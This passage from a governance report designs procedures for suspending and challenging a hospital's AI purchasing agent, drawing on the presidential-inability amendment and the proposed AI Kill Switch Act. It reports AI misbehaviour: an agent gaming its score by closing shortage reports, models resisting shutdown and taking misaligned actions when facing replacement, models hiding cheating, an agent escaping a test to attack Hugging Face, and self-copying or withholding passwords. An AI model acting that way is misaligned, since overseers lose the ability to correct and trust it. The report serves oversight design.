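The pharmacist has to read the anaesthetic orders before transferring them, because the transfer preserves each order exactly. If the agent ordered ten times the right quantity, the pharmacy would approve the error by transferring it. In that case the pharmacist should let the fence block the order and place a corrected order.

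If the officers had told only the bank, payments would have stopped, but suppliers would have kept confirming orders and sending invoices. If they had told only the suppliers, payments already scheduled at the bank would have gone out. The list of services to notify is therefore as important as the speed of the first message, and the hospital has to compile it before any suspension. Otherwise, it may have to rely on the suspended agent to find out which suppliers the agent has been using.

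The hospital's staff should still be able to buy supplies from the same companies. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes an agent's authority inside an online account as derived from the account holder, limited in scope and revocable. On that description, the hospital can revoke the agent's authority and keep the account. This works only if the agent has its own credential. If it logs in with the purchasing staff's password, a supplier can't refuse the agent's orders while accepting the staff's.

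Short-lived credentials help with services that have no fence. If the agent's credential expires every 15 minutes unless the hospital renews it, a supplier that never hears about the suspension will still stop accepting new orders within 15 minutes. But an agent with a daily limit of 2 million dollars could spend it all in one minute, so each credential needs its own spending limit. Expiry also does not cancel orders a supplier has already accepted.

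### Six places to halt an agent

Fences stop an agent's actions where they take effect. Someone can also intervene earlier, in the machinery that produces those actions. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent, and after a halt at any of them, something can still continue.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's production of new output | Provider | Other programs may carry out instructions the model has already given |
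| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The agent's program may try again, use another tool or find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud company | The program can start again on another server |
| The servers running the model | Provider | The agent's program keeps running, with requests already sent |
| The processors in those servers | Chip maker or regulator | Processors already in use keep working, because export controls cover their purchase and not their operation |
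| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects elsewhere remain, and the loss of power may corrupt the logs |

The hospital controls the connections to tools and perhaps the server that runs the agent's program. It needs the provider's help to stop the model and has no access to the provider's processors or power supply. Perez finds no current law that provides for a halt at several sites at once, and none that covers deployment servers, processors or the power supply. He also notes that the list is incomplete. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, the agents communicated through a shared store of software components, and closing that channel would have been another way to interrupt them.

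Perez does not say in which order to use the sites. The hospital should close the connections to tools first, because money leaves through them and closing them does not damage the agent's memory. It can shut down the program's server once someone has copied its contents. It should not cut the power first, even if it could, because that might destroy the records while the bank kept making scheduled payments.

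No halt at any of the six sites recalls a message, cancels a completed payment or restores a record that the agent has changed. Perez proposes delaying the point at which some actions become final. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, and a computer system could keep deleted files recoverable for a time. If the bank held the agent's payments to new suppliers for two hours, a suspension at ten o'clock would stop any made since eight. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them and make exceptions where waiting is dangerous. The hospital might exempt emergency blood orders.

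All of these controls must be out of the agent's reach, because an instruction to stop is only one of the inputs that affect what a model does. In one experiment that Perez describes, models resisted shutdown more often when researchers put the instruction to allow it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that outrank a user's messages. He concludes that an agent should not be able to decide whether a valid command binds it or disable the mechanism that enforces the command. Commercial products have begun to follow this principle. According to Blycha and colleagues, Nvidia released a platform in September 2026 that confines each agent to a closed environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine it if it tries to leave.

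### What to keep, and in what order

Section 4 has no preservation rule because a president who loses the powers of the office keeps their memory, office and staff. A suspended agent may lose its memory, and AI laws barely address the problem. The closest rule Perez finds is in a 2026 Chinese measure on human-like chatbots. It requires providers to store the relevant records when they limit or stop a service because of a major security threat. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would go further and require developers to preserve the weights and operating data.

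The hospital should put up its fences before it copies anything, because copying takes time and the agent can spend money in the meantime. After that, it should start with whatever will disappear soonest. The following order is original:

1. *Logs.* Many systems overwrite old logs automatically, so the first step is to turn that off. The hospital should already be sending a copy of each entry to storage where the agent can add records but can't alter them.
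2. *Working memory.* This is the text the agent is currently working from, along with any temporary files. It vanishes when the program closes, so technicians should freeze the program and copy its memory before they shut it down.
3. *Unfinished tasks.* These include the 40 orders and any messages in transit. The people who take over the purchasing need this list within the hour.
4. *Long-term memory and settings.* The agent's notes on suppliers belong here, as do its standing instructions and the list of tools it could use. If a fraudster planted a false note in March, investigators will look for it here.
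5. *Fine-tuned versions.* If someone has trained the model further on the hospital's own purchasing records, the result is a separate set of weights, and there may be only one copy.
6. *The original weights.* These are the least urgent, because they are already on the provider's disks. The hospital should still ask the provider on the same day to keep the exact version that was running. If an update caused the fault, a test of the next version may find nothing wrong.

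No single party should hold everything. The provider has the weights and may be reluctant to release them to a customer. The hospital should hold the memory and the task list because they contain its business records. The logs are most likely to embarrass one side or the other, so a second copy should go to someone with no stake in the result, such as the outside member of the declaring body. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them. Without such a test, the hospital may not find out that its copy is unreadable until an inquiry is under way.

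In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use", for at least the lifetime of the company, according to the text quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*. Mowshowitz wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. That process includes an interview with the model about its retirement.

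The commitment would help the hospital if its agent ran on a publicly released Anthropic model. It would not cover a version fine-tuned for the hospital alone, or the agent's memory or logs. Anthropic could also withdraw the commitment, which is voluntary. Even if the weights are kept, the model may no longer be running. Anthropic retires models because running them for the public is costly and complicated, so an investigator might need the company to put an old model back into operation before anyone could test it.

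Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) also gives a safety reason for preservation. In some evaluations, Claude models that faced replacement and had no other recourse were motivated to take misaligned actions. If that tendency carries over to real use, an agent that expects deletion has more reason to resist its overseers than one that expects a pause. This evidence comes from tests, so it adds modestly to the case for suspension.

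### Secure what has stopped

On the evening of 5 July 2013, a freight train stopped for the night at Nantes, Quebec, on a slope about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. It was carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil in 72 tank cars, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. The engineer set the hand brakes on all five locomotives and two other cars, then shut down every locomotive but the first. Railway rules required the hand brakes to be able to hold the train alone, and required a test to prove it (Transportation Safety Board of Canada, 2014). The engineer had set too few, so the train was also relying on air brakes, which depended on the one engine still running.

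Later that night the engine caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and the electrical breakers in the cab, as the railway's instructions directed. Air then leaked slowly from the brakes. Just before one in the morning the train began to roll, and at about 1:15 it derailed in the centre of the town. The fire and explosions killed 47 people and, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report Lists Many Contributing Factors in Lac-Megantic Derailment* (2014), destroyed 40 buildings. The investigators identified 18 contributing factors, so the shutdown was only one of several causes.

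The firefighters had a good reason to stop the engine and followed the correct procedure. But the engine was also holding the train in place, and nothing replaced that protection when they turned it off. An AI agent may be doing similar work that nobody has written down. Suppose a supplier will hold the hospital's share of a scarce anaesthetic only if someone renews the reservation every night, and the agent has been doing so for months. If the officers suspend the agent on Tuesday, the reservation lapses on Wednesday and the supplier sells the drug to another hospital. Before a full suspension, or straight after one in an emergency, someone should check what will fail if each of the agent's recurring tasks stops.

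Canada's transport department responded with rules for securing stopped trains. As Perez recounts, it ordered railways to protect the cabs of unattended locomotives from unauthorised entry and to remove their reversers, the handles that set the direction of travel. It also banned them from leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track when it was attached to tank cars loaded with dangerous goods. The safety board separately called for additional physical defences against runaway trains.

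The hospital should likewise disable any automatic process that restarts the agent after a crash, and remove every working credential from the saved copies. As its equivalent of the brake test, it should send the bank a one-dollar payment request with the old credential and confirm that the bank refuses it. It should also assign someone to watch the suspended system and repeat that test every few days, because a routine software update could remove a safeguard without anyone noticing.

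### The substitute and its powers

Under Section 4 the vice president assumes "the powers and duties of the office" as Acting President. The text makes no exceptions, so an Acting President could order a military strike or dismiss a department head, and a president who returned the next week could not fully undo either. The drafters had reason to accept this risk, because they could not predict what emergency might arise while the president was ill, and a country with a partly empowered leader might be unable to respond.

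A hospital needs much less from whoever replaces its purchasing agent. The substitute has to keep the wards supplied until someone decides what to do about the agent, but doesn't need to sign a three-year contract, add new suppliers or close accounts. Narrow powers also give a purchasing manager less reason to suspend the agent for personal gain, because the manager could not use the interval to move the hospital's business to a favoured firm. An original proposal is to let the substitute reorder items from existing suppliers at existing prices, up to 300,000 dollars a day, and require the head of finance to approve anything else. The limit should rise automatically if a critical medicine falls below three days' stock.

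An older model is the fastest substitute to put in place. Perez notes that the Kill Switch bill would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring plans to move operations to a backup system or an earlier version. An earlier version helps if an update caused the fault. It doesn't help if the cause is a fraudster's email or a false note in the agent's memory, because the older model may read the same text and make the same mistake. The older model should start with new credentials and a clean memory, and receive only supplier records that a person has checked. Even if it worked well last year, it may not be safe now, because prices, suppliers and other software may have changed.

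Human staff are less likely to share the agent's fault, but they are much slower. If it takes five minutes to check an invoice by hand, 10,000 invoices will take about 830 hours, or a week's work for 21 people. The hospital can't keep 21 spare clerks, so it has to decide beforehand what to leave undone. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a duty to maintain a defined minimum service when an AI system is interrupted, such as enough to triage patients or authorise payments. He finds no such duty in existing law. For purchasing, the minimum might be a printed list of 60 critical items with a telephone number for each supplier. Staff should use the list to place a day's orders twice a year, because an unused list will contain wrong numbers.

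In the first days, it is probably best for people to buy the critical medicines and for an older model with a low spending limit to reorder bandages and paper. Both must record every order in a form the suspended agent could later read. Otherwise, if the agent returned, its old records would still show those goods as out of stock, and it would buy them again.

### When to suspend only part

Section 4 takes away all of a president's powers or none. An AI agent's authority is easier to divide, and regulators have often found it safer to stop part of a dangerous system than all of it at once. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the American aviation regulator grounded the model immediately in March 2019 but allowed aircraft already in the air to continue to their "soonest planned landing". When the federal car safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature in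 2023, the company sent a software update that added driver alerts and new restrictions, and every affected car stayed on the road. Perez, who describes both episodes, also points out that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the explosion the shutdown was meant to prevent.

A partial suspension is safer when the fault lies in one task that the hospital can block separately and stopping everything would cause harm. The duplicate payments are such a case. The agent is ordering the right goods but paying for some of them twice, so the bank can refuse its payments while the agent keeps ordering. Suppliers usually wait 30 days for payment, which gives the finance office time to pay by hand. A full suspension would stop the orders too and put the supply of anaesthetics at risk.

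Withdrawing only part of the agent's authority is more dangerous when nobody knows what the agent is trying to do. If the agent closes shortage reports to improve its score, and the hospital takes away its access to the reports but lets it go on buying, it might find another way to improve the score, perhaps by overstocking the wards with cheap items so that fewer shortages occur. A fraudster who controls the agent could likewise exploit whatever powers it keeps. In both cases the officers should withdraw all its authority at once, unless an immediate stop would endanger patients. If it would, they should first transfer the critical orders to staff, within an hour if possible, and keep the payments blocked meanwhile.

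The hospital could also let the agent draft orders and have a person approve each one. This keeps the agent's knowledge in use and lets investigators see how it behaves. But people who supervise automated systems tend to defer to them even when the systems are wrong, and they pay less attention when most of the drafts look fine. A clerk who approves 400 sensible orders may well approve the 401st without reading it. This arrangement suits an agent with a known and visible fault, such as ordering the wrong sizes, but it is a poor way to contain one that may be trying to mislead the clerk.

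These choices exist only if someone has built the controls in advance. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 affected every user because the government's order barred foreign nationals and the company could not sort users by nationality. The company had already built a finer control for a different purpose: its public model, Claude Fable 5, passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model and answered the rest. A hospital that wants the same flexibility should give its agent separate credentials for ordering, paying and closing reports, and further separate credentials for critical medicines. If one credential covered everything, the officers could only suspend all of the agent's authority or none of it.

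## Hear the challenge

Once the restrictions are in place, the hospital's agent can no longer spend money, but the officers who suspended it may have been wrong. Under Section 4, a suspended president can object with a one-sentence letter telling the two presiding officers of Congress that "no inability exists". The letter needs no medical report, witnesses or reasons, and the amendment gives neither recipient the power to reject it as unconvincing. Its arrival starts the four-day deadline for renewing the declaration of inability.

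This puts the burden of acting on the people who took the power away. If presidents had to prove their fitness first, the two sides would have to agree on what counted as proof, and someone would have to judge it before the dispute reached Congress. But a deluded president can write the same sentence as a healthy one, so the letter is almost no evidence of the president's condition.

### How Congress settled the deadlines

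In 1965 the two houses of Congress disagreed about how long a dispute should take. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 6* (2024), the Senate's version gave the vice president and cabinet seven days to answer the president's letter and set no specific deadline for Congress to meet or decide. The House wanted to give the vice president and cabinet less time and to set fixed deadlines for Congress. A conference committee from both houses proposed the compromise that became law: four days for the vice president and cabinet to answer, 48 hours for Congress to assemble if it is out of session, and 21 days for it to decide. The House agreed by voice vote on 30 June, and the Senate by 68 to 5 on 6 July.

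Under the Senate's version, a vice president might have kept governing because Congress hadn't yet voted. Under the House's deadlines, the president instead returns to power if Congress runs out of time.

The hospital's officers work in the same organisation and could answer a challenge in two days, which is long enough to collect bank statements and count stock. They need a deadline too, because without one they could leave the challenge unanswered while the agent's records of prices and suppliers went out of date.

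### Who holds the power during the dispute

Under Section 4, the president must wait after sending the letter to see whether the officers reply within four days. The amendment says that he "shall resume the powers and duties of his office unless" they do. Someone who overlooks the "unless" could think that he gets his powers back as soon as the letter arrives and governs until the officers reply. The Congressional Research Service also reads the sentence as requiring him to wait.

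The amendment adds to the confusion by having no separate sentence about who governs while Congress deliberates, but its closing words nearly settle the question. If Congress finds the president unable, the vice president "shall continue" to exercise the powers, and otherwise the president "shall resume" them. Both verbs make sense only if the vice president holds the powers during the deliberation. The framers appear to have shared this understanding, so the best reading is that the vice president governs from the first declaration until the dispute ends. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

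The other reading would also work badly, because a president who regained power for four days could use that time to dismiss the department heads who had signed the declaration, before they could sign again.

The hospital should copy this rule exactly. If a challenge restored the agent's credentials while the officers prepared their answer, a faulty agent could spend 4 million dollars in two days. A fraudster who controlled the agent could regain access just by filing a challenge.

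### Who should contest the suspension

A president writes the letter personally, but several people and organisations could write it for an AI agent, and they differ in what they know and want. The comparison below is original to this report.

The head of purchasing is the natural challenger within the deployer. Her stake in the agent was a good reason to keep her off the declaring body, but it doesn't disqualify her here, because a challenger is supposed to take a side. She may know that one supplier changed its invoices in March, or why the agent prefers a particular distributor. However, she reports to the chief executive, who can tell her to drop the matter. If a regulator or the provider ordered the suspension, the hospital as a whole would be the challenger, because it would be harmed by the interruption.

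Only the provider can run the preserved version of the model on the same inputs to see whether it repeats the mistake. It also knows whether other customers have reported the fault. It wants its product back in service, so it will tend to present the tests that the model passes. But it may prefer not to challenge the suspension if a hearing would make an embarrassing fault public.

Surgeons, patients and suppliers know how the suspension is hurting them, but they usually can't tell whether the agent is fit to work. If a nurse reports that saline is running out, that is a reason to improve the substitute, and her report should go to whoever is running the substitute without waiting for a hearing. The distributor that had been getting nearly half the agent's orders will also want the agent back, and if the officers suspect fraud, they should treat the distributor's enthusiasm as a warning.

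The board could appoint an advocate, perhaps a lawyer or an engineer, for a fixed fee. An advocate has no stake in the result, which helps if the head of purchasing has kept quiet to protect her job and the provider to protect its reputation. But the advocate starts out knowing nothing about the hospital's purchasing and, on a fixed fee, may do very little work. The rules should therefore require the advocate to write an opinion on whether there is a case for restoring the agent, even if the answer is no. That would also prevent a suspension from lasting years because nobody thought to object.

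The agent has the fullest record of what it did and can search thousands of orders in seconds, but it lacks credibility. Most of the models that cheated in the AI Security Institute's tests would not admit it, and an agent may be mistaken about its own reasons even when it is hiding nothing. Its statement is most useful as a guide to evidence that somebody else can check. Suppose the agent replies that 280 of the 300 apparent double payments were for split deliveries, with two invoices for two boxes, and lists the delivery notes. A clerk can check this explanation by the afternoon, without taking the agent's word for it, by asking the suppliers for a random 20 of the notes.

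Hearing the agent's challenge is worthwhile because some suspensions will be mistakes. With the invented figures used earlier to compare voting rules, about 15% of suspensions would involve a sound agent even if suspension required three votes.

A bare denial from the head of purchasing, the provider or the advocate should start the officers' two-day period, just as the president's letter starts the four-day period in Section 4, because a named person is accountable for the denial and the officers already hold most of the records. A bare denial from the agent should not start the period. A president who denies being unfit does so publicly and will have to answer for it, whereas software could send a thousand denials an hour without consequence. The advocate should have to read the agent's statement, so that a mistake no human has noticed can still get a hearing.

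### Corrigibility and the off-switch game

A president who contests a declaration may go on television, telephone senators and rally supporters. AI researchers mostly hope that AI systems will instead be corrigible, an idea that Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set out in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible system tolerates or assists people's attempts to change it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It also preserves their ability to intervene, including in any new programs it creates.

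They also explained why a system that pursues a goal won't do this automatically. Most goals are harder to achieve after a shutdown, so an agent whose only goal is full shelves has a reason to keep itself running. One remedy is to adjust the agent's rewards so that it scores the same whether or not someone presses the off switch. The agent then has no reason to prevent the press, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

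*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models a robot whose goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, though it is uncertain what they are. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a bulk order that is worth +10 to the hospital with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it places the order immediately, the average result is:

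0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it proposes the order to a well-informed pharmacist, she approves the good orders and vetoes the bad ones, which then cost nothing:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The extra 4 is the harm that the veto prevents. An agent that shares the hospital's interests and knows it might be wrong should therefore want the pharmacist to have an off switch.

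The calculation assumes that the pharmacist never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the order is good or bad. The average result of deferring to her is then 6 − 10*e*, which falls below 2 once *e* exceeds 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, an agent does better by deferring only if the human is wrong less often than the agent expects to be. An agent that is 60% sure of its order should defer to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, but one that is 95% sure should defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. This is worrying because a faulty agent may be very sure of itself, and it would then have the least reason to defer when the officers most need it to.

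Waiting can also cause losses. If a supplier will sell the anaesthetics to somebody else within the hour, and the loss would exceed 4, the agent does better to act immediately.

For a suspension, the off-switch game's most important assumption is that the agent has the same goals as the hospital. The agent that closes shortage reports without filling the shelves is scored on the number of reports it closes. A veto would only lower that score, and the pharmacist's disapproval would give the agent no information relevant to its goal. The off-switch game gives a well-designed agent a reason to accept suspension, but the officers can't use it to establish that their agent is well designed. They should therefore rely on controls at the bank and the suppliers, which work whether or not the agent consents.

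The agent may therefore state its case by explaining its payments and pointing to records. But in the meantime it may not place orders, ask suppliers to complain on its behalf, copy itself elsewhere, or withhold a password until someone reinstates it. If it does any of these things, the officers have new grounds for suspension, even if the original complaint turns out to be wrong.

### A persuasive witness

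Even a statement can do harm if the agent is good enough at arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Debaters learn to argue either side, so skill at debating doesn't show that someone is right.

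Officers checking invoices against bank statements are probably harder to mislead than people deciding whether to give to charity. But the off-switch example shows how much harm persuasion could do. If the agent talks the pharmacist into approving half of the harmful orders, the average result falls from 6 to 4. If it talks her into approving all of them, the result is 2, the same as if she had no veto.

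The hospital should take the agent's statement in writing, so that everyone reads the same account and there is a record of it. In a conversation, the agent could adapt its argument to each listener. Technicians can obtain the statement by running a copy of the saved agent on a machine with no outside connections. Using a copy leaves the original memory untouched for investigators.

A limit of 500 words seems reasonable for both the agent's statement and the officers' reply. Some true explanations are complicated, so the agent should also be able to attach a list of order numbers and delivery notes of any length. It should get a second statement only if it can point to new evidence.

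Before the deciding body reads the statement, an auditor who has no part in the decision should check each factual claim against records the agent could not have altered, and mark it as confirmed, contradicted or impossible to check. A warning that the hospital will run out of a named anaesthetic on Friday can go through, because someone can count the vials. A warning that patients will suffer should come out unless the agent can say which patients and why. Members of the deciding body can send questions in writing through the auditor.

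They should also read the statement themselves. An AI assistant that summarised it for them might follow instructions hidden in the text, just as the purchasing agent might follow instructions hidden in a supplier's email.

These rules will sometimes weaken a good case, but the head of purchasing or the advocate can make it in person. People are better at judging how far to trust a colleague than how far to trust a fluent machine.

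### The AI Kill Switch Act

The closest legal model for such a challenge is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The details below come from the sponsor's print of 13 July, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the same size thresholds, penalties and exception for testing in the introduced bill. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it in January, when he joins the leadership of a Democratic House.

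The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could order such a company to restrict its system or shut it down. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement.

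Before giving an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these events counts, provided that it happens outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least 100 million dollars in economic damage;
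- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second requires harm. Read literally, the last would cover the hospital's agent when it closes shortage reports to improve its score. The definition alone would not prevent an official from shutting down a national model for that, although a sensible official would not do so and the order has to be proportionate to the incident.

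The power is also narrower than its supporters suggest. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". But under the bill's text, a danger that has not yet produced an incident would not justify an order. Credible risk matters only when the Secretary writes rules about the controls companies must build.

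A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the operating data the system reports back), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Defying an emergency order could cost up to 20 million dollars a day, and other violations up to 2 million.

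| | Section 4 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who suspends | The vice president and at least eight principal officers | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials |
| Who may object | The president | The company that received the order |
| Deadline for objecting | None | 48 hours to petition the Secretary, 60 days to petition the court |
| Position during the dispute | The vice president keeps the powers | The order stays in force |
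| Who decides | Congress, if the officers renew their declaration | The Secretary, and the court if the company asks |
| Time allowed for the decision | 21 days, plus up to 48 hours to assemble | Five days for the Secretary, no limit for the court |

The bill shares Section 4's most important protection, which is that an objection does not restore the powers. But its first hearing is much weaker than Section 4's, because the Secretary would rule on a complaint about the Secretary's own order, much as if the vice president decided whether to accept the president's letter.

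The 48-hour deadline is also too short. OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, and a company may need at least as long to work out what its model did. A petition containing only a denial would meet the deadline, but it would probably achieve little because nobody independent would hear it.

The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one. A company that repaired the fault in the third month would have missed both deadlines and would depend on the Secretary's goodwill. Customers cannot petition. If the Secretary shut down the model behind the hospital's agent, the hospital might receive a notice, but the bill would give it no right to object or to ask for a week to move its anaesthetic orders to staff. Nor does the bill expressly protect an agent's memory, which the hospital may hold and which investigators may need as much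 as the weights.

### Objections to the bill

In *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, O'Grady (2026) argues that a required kill switch is a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. In 1994 researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised parties exploit the same access. O'Grady concedes that the comparison is limited, because the chip exposed private messages, while a kill switch would take systems offline.

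The objection is weak for a model on the provider's own servers, because the provider can already stop running it. Under the bill, the government would only send an order, which the company would carry out. An attacker would have to break into the company or forge an order, and the government could guard against forgery with the same kind of digital signatures that the hospital's officers use. O'Grady's argument is much stronger for models that customers run on their own machines, because the company might have to build a remote control that doesn't yet exist. A thief who obtained it could shut down every customer's model at once.

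Shutting down an AI system may also be dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the switch would create new risks for critical infrastructure, and that the law should concentrate on testing, secure design and resilience. The bill partly addresses this. When writing the rules on shutdown controls, the Secretary must take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and consider requiring backup plans. An emergency order, however, must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not require the Secretary to weigh the damage the shutdown might cause. Adding a sentence to the bill could create that requirement.

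O'Grady thinks CISA would have too much discretion, and The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. An administration could misuse it against a company it disliked, and the company would stay shut down while it contested the decision. The best reply is that the government already has such power and uses it with fewer rules. After the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in June, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein found no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, the government should use its power over frontier AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The bill would at least define the incident, require a report to Congress and provide for review by a court. But it would not repeal the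 export controls, so an administration could still use them to avoid the new procedure.

The bill's exception for testing may exclude the incident that prompted the bill. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, opens his case with the OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside the test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. Some exception makes sense because companies need to be able to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without risking an order to shut down. Supporters could argue that the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Congress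 should state that the exception ends when a system leaves the controlled environment.

O'Grady also calls revenue and computing power poor measures of danger. He is right that a small company could release a dangerous agent. The bill lets the Secretary revise its definitions each year, which helps but also increases the discretion O'Grady complains about.

A different bill, Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch but let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study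 the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes Paul as saying that it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor.

Lieu's cost and revenue thresholds would exempt most prescription software, but not the large models that some of it runs on. Kennedy's approach would remove the fear of a vindictive administration, but each company would judge its own product and customers would have no public official to petition. If the provider switched off the model behind the purchasing agent, the hospital could rely only on its contract.

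## Decide whether to extend the suspension or restore the authority

Nine officials can suspend a president under Section 4, but if the president objects, extending the suspension requires two-thirds of the members voting in each house of Congress. If no seats are vacant and everyone votes, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators, so the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators is enough to restore the president's authority.

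The president also regains power if Congress lets the 21 days run out or, according to the Congressional Research Service, decides not to vote. Congressional leaders who wanted the president back could try to delay the vote.

### Why lasting suspension is harder than removal

Removing a president permanently through impeachment takes fewer votes than keeping one suspended. Impeachment requires a simple majority of the House, and conviction requires two-thirds of the Senate. If every member votes, impeachment takes 218 House votes, and keeping a president suspended takes 72 more.

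The Congressional Research Service explains that the drafters chose the higher number because they feared political abuse. Lewis Powell, the president-elect of the American Bar Association, told a Senate subcommittee that a president who had recovered "should not be harassed by a possibly hostile Congress". John Feerick, who helped frame the amendment, quotes Powell in the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Succession Amendment—Section 4*.

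Section 4 also requires less before the vote than impeachment does. Impeachment requires a charge and a trial, and the president governs until the Senate convicts. Under Section 4 the president is already out of power when Congress votes, and the amendment doesn't specify what evidence Congress must hear. Feerick lists as an open question whether Congress could set up a joint committee to gather information about the president's condition. If this quicker procedure also needed fewer votes, a president's opponents would have good reason to prefer it to impeachment.

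A weakness of that argument is that Congress can't start Section 4 without the vice president. The two-thirds rule matters most when the vice president and cabinet have turned against a healthy president. Its drawback is that just over a third of one house can return power to a president who is incapacitated.

A president who loses the vote may appeal again, and the text sets no limit on the number of appeals. Senator Bayh told the House Judiciary Committee that a president would "be very careful in making a second appeal", because frequent appeals would affect how Congress saw the president's mental capacity. This might restrain a healthy president, but a deluded one would probably keep appealing. The officers may also issue new declarations as many times as they like, though a restored president would probably have dismissed the department heads who signed the first.

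### Whether silence should restore an AI agent

One reason to restore a suspended AI agent by default is that the officers who suspended it then have to justify keeping it off. Without a deadline, they could leave the hospital's purchasing agent switched off for years and never explain why. If the agent will return unless they prove their case by a deadline, they have to collect bank statements and stock counts while the records are fresh. Restoring the agent by default also protects the people who depend on it. Staff working from a printed list of critical items can keep the operating theatres supplied for a while, but the wards will run short of other things.

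The case against restoring the purchasing agent's authority by default is stronger. Restoring a president by default protects the voters' choice, but that reason doesn't apply to an agent nobody elected. A missed deadline also isn't evidence of whether the agent works, since the people deciding may have missed it because one of them was ill.

With the invented figures used earlier to compare voting rules, about 85% of the agents suspended by three votes out of five are faulty. If the deadline passes and nobody has learned anything new, the figure is still 85%. Restoring the agent is then the better choice only if

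0.15 × (harm from keeping a sound agent suspended) > 0.85 × (harm from restoring a faulty one)

For restoration by default to be the right rule, the first harm would have to be nearly six times the second. In the earlier examples it was at most a fifth of the second, so the rule would be a bad one for the hospital. It could be right for a system that balances a power grid, where every hour of suspension is dangerous.

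Delay also favours whoever profits from the agent. If the provider knew that the agent would regain its authority after 21 days, it could delay handing over the logs until then.

### The Boeing 737 MAX grounding

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used the opposite default for the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model on 11 March, and the European regulator did so the next day. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the model, but grounded it on 13 March after receiving new evidence from the second crash site and from satellites.

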